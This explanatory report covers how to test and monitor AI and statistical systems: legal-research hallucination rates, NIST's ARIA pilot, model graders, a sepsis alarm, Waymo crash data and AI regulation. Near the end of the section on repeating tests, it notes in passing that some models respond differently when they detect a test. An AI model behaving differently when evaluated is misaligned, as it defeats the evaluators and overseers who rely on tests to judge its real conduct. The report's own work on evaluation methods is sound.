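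*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. The study's 2024 preprint reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. With 202 questions, the 95% margin of error on each hallucination rate is five to seven percentage points, so the gap between the two products is unlikely to be due to chance. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so a perfect description of GPT-4's training data would have applied equally to the tool and to GPT-4 on its own, despite their different hallucination rates.

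A law firm should be careful about using these percentages as forecasts. The researchers designed the questions to resemble legal research but did not sample them from lawyers' actual requests, and a firm that works mostly on new legislation would have a different mix. They also counted an incomplete answer as correct if everything in it was true, which may be too lenient for a lawyer who needs every relevant exception. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the study also appears to cover older versions of the products. A firm could still use the scoring rules to test the current versions on its own questions.

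Such an evaluation would need permission, however. Westlaw had not made its tool generally available for research. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that almost signed an AI product licence that forbade any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

### How far benchmark scores carry over

A buyer can instead compare models in minutes using the public benchmark scores that developers publish. These scores are useful for making a shortlist, because a model that can't follow a simple written instruction in a benchmark is unlikely to follow the council's prompt.

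Predicting a failure rate in one application is much harder. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions in an earlier legal study that LLRX describes, compared with 43% in the study by Magesh and colleagues. The studies used different questions and definitions of hallucination, which may account for the whole difference. If one legal test predicts another this poorly, a general exam score is an even weaker guide to how an assistant will handle one council's housing policies. Ho and colleagues add that top models' scores can bunch together near the maximum, and that a model may have seen the questions in training. Experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Bean and colleagues showed that results also depend on the users.

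In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”*, a University of Michigan white paper, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue for testing AI systems in actual use. They ran no new experiment but worked through two examples. In one, a hospital is buying software that turns a recorded consultation into a written summary for the patient. A benchmark would compare the summaries with human-written ones. The hospital's purchasing officer may care more about clinicians' time, patients' health and costs, so the model with the best benchmark score may be the wrong one to buy. In the other example, a social media company uses a model to flag offensive posts. An accurate model could still be too slow, or could wrongly remove many posts by one minority group. Jabbour and colleagues recommend user studies and shadowing, which is much like a silent trial.

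Their argument about what benchmarks leave out is convincing, but it doesn't establish how badly benchmarks predict failures in real applications. To measure that, researchers could run ten models in each of 20 real applications and compare the failure rates with the models' public scores. The correlation might be strong for safety problems that are similar in every application, such as abusive language, and weak for questions about one organisation's documents.

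### Scripts and real users in NIST's pilot

NIST's pilot evaluation, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), compared scripted tests with human use. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning travel. The tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that reveals the ending of a series might also reveal private data.

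In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script of three to eight prompts. In red teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, 19 people used the applications for ordinary purposes and filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators then assessed the conversations. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 (worst) for three of the applications.

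| | Travel planner | TV assistant | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts, scored by annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, scored by annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Field testing, scored by annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, scored by users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The columns cover applications that do different tasks, so they don't show which model is best. But within each column, the script was a poor guide to ordinary use. It made the travel planner look much safer than field testing did, and the meal planner much riskier.

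Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the meal planner: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model handles isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts don't resemble real requests. The first can't be the full explanation, because the annotators also gave the field conversations a much lower risk score than the scripted ones. The prompts support the third. Several read like replies, such as "Actually, this is what I meant", though whoever wrote them could not have known what the application would say first. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the score of 6.30 comes from very few prompts and the annotators answered some extra questions about the human conversations.

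Users and annotators disagreed in both directions, so there is reason to collect both views. A tenant can tell whether an answer was clear but may not notice that the deadline in it is wrong. Like METR's programmers, users can also misjudge how much time a tool saves. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Colorado in which staff who assessed benefit claims liked an AI tool for gathering facts but showed no time saving. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, so other organisations can now try the approach on their own tasks.

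### Collecting requests and writing the rules

The council's best source of test cases is a random sample of questions tenants have asked. If the assistant is new, the council can use questions from emails and phone calls, or run a pilot in which a small group of tenants try it while housing officers check every answer. People write differently to a chatbot than to an officer, so the council should replace the old emails with questions from the pilot as soon as it has enough.

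Analysts can then group the requests by task, such as repairs, rent and evictions, and by the harm a wrong answer could do. Eviction questions may be rare, so the council should sample extra ones and reweight the results, as the hospital did with dialysis patients.

Getting suitable requests is often the hardest part. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that were using or about to use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for summarising medical reports. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) found that 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or generating relevant test data. Testers used application-specific data in nine projects and standard benchmarks in five, with the benchmarks mainly covering general risks such as toxic content. Most projects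 had only a few hundred test cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Some testers used a language model to produce questions. One firm testing a road safety chatbot had a model write questions from the same document that the chatbot searched. This is quick, but every such question has an answer in the document, so the test can't show what happens when a driver asks about something the document leaves out. Another firm took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and wrong numbers. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, but the failure rate on damaged queries isn't an estimate of the rate on normal ones.

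Privacy makes real requests harder to use. A tenant's message may mention an illness or a violent partner, and five of the Singapore projects reported problems with confidentiality, privacy or security. Removing personal details can spoil a test case. If the analysts replace the date on an eviction notice with a blank, the assistant can no longer calculate the deadline. They could instead move all the dates in the message by the same number of days, as long as no rule changed between the original dates and the new ones. They could also keep the original messages on the council's own computers and let only a few authorised people grade the answers.

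People who know the work should write the scoring rules. At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, an application summarises patients' reports and recommends follow-up examinations. A general score for summary quality might give every fact equal weight, but a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary unacceptable. The testing firm therefore also compared the extracted facts with an expert's list, then applied the decision tree in the medical guidelines to those facts to find the correct recommendation. These checks help locate a fault. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault is in a step after the extraction.

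Even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" can have more than one definition. It can mean that the documents support everything in an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If the assistant promises a repair within three days and the council's policy gives no time limit, the answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second. The rules also need to cover refusals, since an assistant can avoid giving wrong deadlines by refusing every question. Testers of the Changi Airport chatbot measured how many of its refusals were to questions it should have answered.

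Singapore's organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot provides good evidence about the practical difficulties of testing but none about how well the applications worked. Its report also contains doubtful advice on sample sizes. In a guest article, a founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to give 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 is only 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

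### Correcting a model grader's mistakes

Two good answers to a tenant's question can share hardly any words, so a computer can't grade them by exact match. Experts can grade them, but slowly. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a second language model as a grader, usually with some human review. Jabbour and colleagues recommend that the grader be a different model from the one under test, because a model may give higher scores to answers in its own style. They also recommend checking the grader's scores against human judgements.

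Suppose the assistant answers 2,000 requests and the grader marks 250 answers as failures, a measured failure rate of 12.5%. Housing officers then check a random 125 of those 250 and find that 80 are real failures. They also check a random 350 of the 1,750 answers that passed and find 8 failures. Scaling both samples up gives the following estimates:

| | Real failures | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
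| Grader marks as failures | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| Grader passes | 40 | 1,710 | 1,750 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The corrected failure rate is 200 out of 2,000, or 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The officers read 475 answers to get this estimate. Although the grader made many mistakes, using it still gave a smaller margin than reading 475 answers at random without it, which would have given a margin of about 2.4 points.

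The table also gives the grader's error rates. It catches 160 of 200 real failures, so u = 0.80, and wrongly fails 90 of 1,800 good answers, so v = 0.05. If θ is the true failure rate and m the measured one, then

m = uθ + v(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (m − v) ÷ (u − v)

For these answers, θ = (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, as before. The formula is useful for a later batch that nobody has checked by hand. If the grader marks 8.75% of that batch as failures, the corrected rate is 5%. The real failure rate has halved, but the uncorrected rate has fallen by less than a third, because most of the answers the grader now marks as failures are good ones.

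A small error in v changes the estimate a lot, as in the hospital's estimate of prevalence from its alerts. If v were 7% instead of 5%, the first estimate would be 7.5% instead of 10%. The error rates can also differ by task. A grader that reliably notices a wrong phone number may miss a wrong legal deadline, so the officers should check enough eviction answers to calculate separate error rates for those answers.

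The formula stops working if the grader's error rates change. Suppose the council switches to a new model that makes just as many mistakes but words them more convincingly, so the grader catches only half of them. The measured rate falls from 12.5% to 9.5%, and applying the formula with the old error rates gives a corrected rate of 6%, although the true rate is still 10%. The council would wrongly conclude that the new model had removed two-fifths of the failures. Officers therefore need to check a fresh sample of answers whenever the model or the grader changes.

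All of this assumes that the officers judge correctly, which is doubtful when answers are open-ended. In NIST's pilot, annotators asked whether an application had broken its rules chose "unable to determine" 15% of the time, excluding cases where an earlier answer made the question unnecessary. Of their definite judgements, 29% were violations, compared with 18% in a smaller set of calibrated judgements. The sets may differ in other ways, but a change of this size could easily exceed the difference between two models. The council can have two officers grade some answers separately, then clarify the rule wherever they often disagree.

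### Repeating the test when the model changes

The council should keep its test requests and run them again whenever the model, prompt, documents or filters change. Testing the old and new versions on the same requests measures the change more precisely than testing each on a separate sample. Suppose the old version fails 120 of 1,000 requests and the new one fails 90, because it fixes 50 failures and introduces 20. The failure rate falls by 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. With separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be about 2.7 points. The council can also read the 20 new failures. If most of them concern evictions, it may reasonably keep the old version despite the new one's lower failure rate.

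A developer with permission to use past conversations can test a new model in the same way before releasing it. The first message in each conversation works well as a test case, but later messages are harder to reuse. A tenant who wrote "no, the other bathroom" was correcting something the old model said, and the reply may make no sense after the new model's answer. Testers can keep the old conversation up to a certain point and grade only the new model's next answer, but the new model is then continuing a conversation that may differ from one it would have had itself. Testers need new users to find out how whole conversations with the new model go.

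The stored requests also become less useful over time. Tenants start asking about new policies, and the test set becomes a less independent check as staff adjust the prompt to fix the failures it reveals. Regularly adding recent requests and hiding some from those staff reduces both problems.

A vendor can update a model without changing its name, so the council won't always know when the model has changed. The council can ask for a contract that requires notice of updates, and it can run the same small set of requests every week. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model was updated, because many models can answer the same question differently each time. Three of the Singapore projects had trouble getting repeatable results. If a request fails 20% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, but five independent runs have only a 33% chance of all missing it. The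 weekly requests should look like tenants' ordinary messages, because some models respond differently when they detect a test.

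## Monitoring after release and reading operational data

When a hospital tests its sepsis alarm, it learns how well the alarm works on its current patients. Within a year, a new kidney unit may have brought in sicker patients, the laboratory may have replaced its equipment, nurses may record vital signs differently, and the vendor may have updated the software. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists similar causes of decline in medical AI, along with new diseases and new clinical guidelines. Some changes are slow, like those that made EuroSCORE less accurate over a decade of heart surgery. Others, such as a broken link to the laboratory, can suddenly make a model's inputs unusable.

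According to the same paper, checks after release are often manual and sporadic, and patients may have suffered significant harm by the time clinicians notice a decline. Sporadic checking also makes it hard to know how often deployed models get worse, because hospitals have no record of declines they didn't check for. But the delay in finding a fault is easy to estimate. If a hospital checks its alarm once a year, a fault that starts at a random time will be six months old on average when the check finds it. If the fault makes the alarm miss five more patients a month, it will have missed 30 more patients by then.

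### A monitoring plan

A monitoring plan sets a limit for each check and decides in advance what happens when a result crosses it. For the sepsis alarm, it might look like this:

| Check | How often | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with no recent blood count in the alarm's data | Daily | Twice the usual share | Technicians look for a broken connection |
| Share of patients flagged | Weekly | Outside last year's range | Analysts compare the inputs with last year's |
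| Sepsis cases missed | Monthly | 16 out of 50 | Doctors read the records of the missed cases |
| Sepsis cases missed among dialysis patients | Every six months | 10 points above the rate in the original test | Doctors consider switching the alarm off for these patients |
| Net value of the alarm, 20E − U | Every six months | Below the contract's pass mark of 600 | The hospital withdraws the alarm unless it can fix the cause |

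The daily and weekly checks need no reference labels, so they can catch a fault within days. But they can also react to harmless changes, and they miss concept shift, where the inputs look the same but mean something different. So the hospital also needs regular samples of cases with known outcomes. *RAISE* (2023), a set of proposals for the safe use of AI in radiology, recommends tracking sensitivity and specificity over time and comparing the model's output with clinicians' diagnoses. It calls for a full clinical review and a repeat of the original quality control study if performance falls.

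The right response depends on the cause. If the laboratory link is broken, someone should repair it, because retraining the model on the faulty records would only fit it to records with missing results. If the patients have changed, retraining on recent cases may help. But the retrained model is a new model, so the hospital should run it silently on fresh cases before it replaces the old one. The plan should also name someone who can switch the alarm off at night or on a weekend.

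### Choosing an alarm limit

The monthly limit of 16 missed cases comes from a control chart, a graph of repeated measurements with a line marking results that would be unusual if nothing had changed. Suppose the hospital sees 50 patients with sepsis a month, and the alarm had a sensitivity of 80% when the hospital tested it. The alarm should then miss about 10 a month, but the number will vary by chance. If the cases are independent, the number missed follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of

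√(50 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 2.8

A limit two standard deviations above the average is 15.7, so the hospital investigates at 16 misses. A limit three standard deviations above is 18.5, so it investigates at 19. The exact binomial probabilities are as follows:

| | Investigate at 16 misses | Investigate at 19 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm each month, if sensitivity is still 80% | 3.1% | 0.25% |
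| Average time between false alarms | 2.7 years | 33 years |
| Chance of detection each month, if sensitivity falls to 70% | 43% | 14% |
| Average time to detection at 70% | 2.3 months | 7.1 months |
| Chance of detection each month, if sensitivity falls to 60% | 90% | 66% |

The limit of three standard deviations that engineers often use would be a poor choice here. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the alarm would miss five more patients a month. With that limit, about 36 extra patients would go unflagged before the chart signalled a problem, compared with about 12 with the lower limit. The lower limit would lead to one unnecessary investigation every 2.7 years.

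*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts two views of monitoring. In the first, monitoring is repeated validation to find out whether performance has changed. In the second, it is meant to minimise people's exposure to a faulty model, which is a reason to set a lower limit for triggering an investigation when investigations are cheap and missed cases are dangerous.

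Tracking many groups of patients creates more false alarms. If the hospital kept separate charts for 20 groups, each with a 3.1% chance of a false alarm per month, there would be a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month. Small groups also have too few cases for a monthly chart. If only four dialysis patients develop sepsis in a month, a single extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity by 25 percentage points. The plan therefore combines six months of their results, although the hospital will take longer to notice a problem that affects only them.

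### When a useful alarm looks useless

The calculations so far have assumed that the alarm doesn't affect the outcomes used to judge it, but alarms are meant to change what staff do. If a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment stops an infection from becoming sepsis, the record shows an alert for a patient who never had sepsis, and an analyst would count it as a false alarm.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. An alarm flags 240 of them, along with 960 patients who would not develop it. The alarm's true sensitivity is 80% and its true positive predictive value is 20%. The next table shows the values the hospital would calculate from its records if the alerts led to treatment that prevented some of the 240 cases.

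| Share of flagged cases prevented | None | Half | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis after an alert | 240 | 120 | 48 |
| Recorded sepsis without an alert | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 44% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 20% | 10% | 4% |

The model is the same in every column, but it looks worst where the hospital makes the best use of it. A manager who saw only the last two rows might switch it off. Retraining the model on the new records could also do harm. Patients like those it used to flag seldom develop sepsis in these records, so the retrained model would stop flagging them, and staff would stop treating them early.

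*Designing monitoring strategies* calls this effect performativity and notes that researchers have also found it elsewhere, including in recommendation engines. Performativity can also make a model look better than it is, as may have happened when staff at Mount Sinai Morningside looked for delirium in flagged patients.

The number of missed cases in the table barely needs correcting. It stays at 60 per 10,000 patients because patients without an alert got no extra treatment. The hospital can safely track this number as long as the alarm doesn't change how staff treat unflagged patients, for instance by making staff less watchful. But the number also rises when sepsis becomes more common, and it doesn't measure how many alerts are justified.

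To find that out, the hospital could withhold a random share of the alerts. If it withheld 10% of the 1,200 alerts, about 24 of the 120 patients affected would develop sepsis. The hospital would then correctly estimate the positive predictive value at 20%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. But if early treatment prevents half of such cases, about 12 of those 24 patients would have avoided sepsis if the hospital had sent their alerts.

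Withholding alerts is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether the alarm helps, as in an ordinary randomised trial. Once there is good evidence that the alarm prevents sepsis, withholding alerts to measure its accuracy better is very hard to defend. The hospital could instead withhold alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who probably have the least to gain, but it would then learn little about patients with the highest scores. In either case, an ethics committee should review the plan, staff should remain free to treat anyone they are worried about, and someone independent should be able to stop the experiment.

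The hospital can also try to estimate what would have happened, using alerts that staff happened not to act on. Suppose they left 300 of the 1,200 flagged patients without early treatment, and 36 of these developed sepsis. That is only 12%, because staff tended to leave the healthier-looking patients untreated. Dividing the patients by risk score reveals the difference:

| | Flagged | Left untreated | Untreated patients who developed sepsis |
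|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 600 | 50 | 16, or 32% |
| Lower scores | 600 | 250 | 20, or 8% |

The two groups are equally large among flagged patients, so the estimate for all of them is the average of 32% and 8%, which gives the correct figure, 20%. This method does not withhold treatment from anyone, but it assumes that within each group, staff chose whom to treat for reasons unrelated to the risk of sepsis. If a nurse treated some patients because they seemed confused, and nobody recorded the confusion, the untreated patients would be healthier than the treated ones and the estimate would be too low. The estimate also becomes unreliable if staff act on nearly every alert, because few untreated patients remain.

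Doctors could also review a sample of alerts and judge whether each patient needed attention, using only what the record contained when the alert fired. Their judgement would not depend on whether treatment later worked, although they may disagree about borderline cases. A hospital that can't ethically withhold alerts will probably learn most by combining these reviews with the count of missed cases.

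### Disengagements and crash reports

US rules require companies that operate automated vehicles to report many incidents, so outsiders can see that operational data is valuable but easy to misread. Lin and colleagues compare three sources of evidence.

| Source | What it records | What it can support | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Disengagements and mileage during testing | A picture of each company's test activity | Which company's system is safer |
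| Federal crash reports | Crashes that meet the reporting rules | Finding incidents that need investigation | Risk per mile |
| Mileage-adjusted studies | Crashes and miles, compared with a human benchmark | A comparison with people driving in similar conditions | Safety in other places or conditions |

A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle's automation switches off or its human driver takes over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes its disengagement reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies. A company that looks for faults on crowded city streets will have more disengagements than one that tests in quiet suburbs. A cautious test driver will also take over more often than a careless one, so a lower rate could be a bad sign. Older reports left out tests on private roads, in simulation and outside the state. California has since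 adopted broader reporting rules, so anyone comparing old and new figures also has to account for changes in what companies report.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order, mainly to identify defects and recalls. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) shows how much work it takes to use the reports for anything else. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. They started with 1,692 records of vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision in certain conditions. Some incidents appeared more than once; for example, the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had each reported every Cruise crash. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded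 incidents on private property, crashes with a human at the controls, and events such as a parking gate touching a car, which left 736.

Finally, they read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if an ordinary car had been involved. Only 159 crashes, or 22%, met or possibly met this standard. Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, accounted for 89 of them and Cruise for 50. Cruise's lower count doesn't show that it was safer, because nobody outside Cruise can calculate a crash rate to compare with Waymo's. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies publish little or none, and no national rule requires them to.

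In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the amount of damage that triggers a crash report. Most of the crashes reported earlier were very minor, so the number of reports could fall sharply even if driving doesn't improve.

### How many miles would be enough

People care most about deaths, but these are rare even with human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

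Their method is the one behind the rule of three, with each mile as a trial. At the human rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

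The calculation assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 580 million after two. Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much more driving. If automated vehicles caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were better. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, it would take 161 million miles.

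Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing their vehicles. A researcher objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers have usually collected a lot of other evidence before a car goes on the road, and a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to it. This is a good reason to treat mileage as one part of a safety argument, but developers still need it because the earlier evidence comes mainly from simulations and tests whose relation to real deaths is uncertain.

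### Waymo's analysis and its critics

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Its latest analysis compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
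|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The count of serious crashes may be slightly low, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm them and lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

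The mileage doesn't settle the question of deaths, however. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to find a statistically significant difference, and it reports deaths only as part of broader categories. The national figure used by Kalra and Paddock also covers motorways and all kinds of vehicles, whereas Waymo's analysis covers only passenger cars on ordinary streets. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding motorways. At that rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, about six human-driven vehicles would be expected to be in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's rate were the same, it would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, so it would need at most one to meet the usual standard of evidence. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon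 University, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that a billion miles are needed to know how deaths will turn out.

Waymo compares its vehicles' crash rate with that of the average human driver, which is estimated from police records and traffic data. The company designed its method to follow the RAVE checklist, a published set of recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of automated vehicles and people. Researchers from Waymo and IIHS helped write the checklist. Studies that follow it should match the types of crash, places, roads and driving conditions as closely as possible.

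Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Dividing Waymo's crashed vehicles by its miles and comparing the result with the 1.9 figure would make Waymo look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it should.

Other choices favor Waymo. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the missing crashes. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo has to report its own crashes, but a national estimate may be wrong for a particular city.

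The choice of area makes a larger difference in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27, or 1.87 after the same allowance for unreported crashes. Most of the gap probably arises because they used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but 64% below 1.87. Waymo's weighting is probably fairer to cars that spend their time in crowded districts. In Phoenix, the two benchmarks are almost identical after the adjustment.

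Some critics would rather compare Waymo with drivers who are better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards: Waymo's model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, and Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adjusts to the context. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes Waymo prevents if its cars replace typical driving. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular crash was avoidable, or whether a city should replace professional drivers with robotaxis.

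Researchers who compared Waymo's robotaxis with professional drivers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in New York City's data and definitions. As Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, the study had found that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire cars. The result would have been weak even with perfect data, since it rested on three Waymo crashes where the for-hire rate implied two, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. In the current summary of the report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans calls Waymo's early record encouraging but still wants companies to compare themselves with professional drivers. Waymo replies that no public data allow a reliable comparison with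 such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

Another criticism is that Waymo evaluates itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which defends the company's figures, quotes an expert who admitted that the analysis would be more credible if someone else had done it. Teoh and colleagues have since provided an outside check. In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is very close to Waymo's own, even though the researchers used a different method. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage and judged crashes from short, sometimes redacted descriptions, although they counted doubtful cases against the company.

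They found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This explains some of the difference in injuries, but probably not most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did.

These results do not automatically apply to new conditions. Waymo's analysis leaves out motorways, and its cities get little snow, so a city with icy winters would need its own evidence. The independent results also varied among the cities studied. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes.

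A long record can also hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions and uses a separate process to judge whether each new version is safe enough to release. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over the next 10 million miles, it would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but the overall rate since the service began would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70. A control chart of the latest 10 million miles would show the problem much more clearly, because 13 or more crashes would occur only 2% of the time at the old rate. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so such a chart could work within weeks if outsiders had up-to-date figures. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current federal system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets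 expand. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage by month, location and type of operation.

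## What regulators require and who can supply it

As of late 2026, AI rules differ in the evidence they require. California requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires evidence about both data and performance, though its most demanding parts don't apply yet. The US government tells its own agencies to test systems before relying on them. None of these rules would require a private hospital to test a sepsis alarm on its own patients before switching it on, so a hospital that wants such a test has to arrange it on its own initiative.

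### California's training data summaries

AB 2013, the law whose first summaries disappointed Shen and colleagues, took effect on January 1, 2026. California's Civil Code section 3111 requires a developer to post a summary on its website before it offers Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. The summary must cover 12 items, including the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, the collection dates, any personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The item closest to performance is a description of how the data further the system's intended purpose. A developer could complete all 12 items without testing the system. A typical sepsis alarm predicts a risk and generates no text or images, so the law wouldn't cover it.

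The law defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning by the developer, according to the text in ETO's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Developers should therefore describe their test data too, and a deployer could use that description to judge whether the developer's results are likely to apply locally. But the 12 items don't require developers to identify which data they used for testing or report how the system scored.

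The published summaries are also very broad. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups data from across its systems into categories such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data. A buyer could not use it to tell how two OpenAI models differ.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, is trying to overturn the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. A district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the summaries help the public decide whether to use a model, or rely on what it produces, instead of choosing another. California's attorney general made much the same argument on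 appeal, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, so developers still have to publish the summaries.

The state's argument makes sense for people who want to avoid models trained on personal data. It is much weaker for people deciding whether to rely on a model's answers, because models trained on the same data can perform very differently, as the six speech recognition models did. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a ruling for xAI could invalidate other transparency laws. A law requiring developers to publish test results might face the same challenge if the court doubted the state's power to compel factual statements about AI products in general.

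### The European Union's AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a general-purpose model (the Act's term for a developer that puts a system or model on the market) to publish a summary of the content used to train it, following a template from the European Commission's AI Office. This rule has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The summary is meant mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. For example, a publisher could learn from it that a model's developer collected pages from its website. The council in the earlier example could not use the summary to work out how often its assistant would give tenants the wrong deadline.

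The Act requires more of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and some built into regulated products. Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. As reproduced in *Article 10 data and data governance*, it requires data sets to take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is intended to be used. This is unusually close to the idea of a setting of use, but it applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", which the provider defines. If a vendor sells a sepsis alarm for adults on general wards across Europe, its data should reflect such wards in general, but the article does not require cases from the particular hospital that buys it.

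Article 10 also lets a provider meet the requirement for appropriate statistical properties through a combination of data sets. Read literally, this could let a provider use rural patients in the training data to make up for having none in the test data. The combined data would look balanced, but the test would provide no evidence of how the system performs on rural patients. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the test data to be representative on their own.

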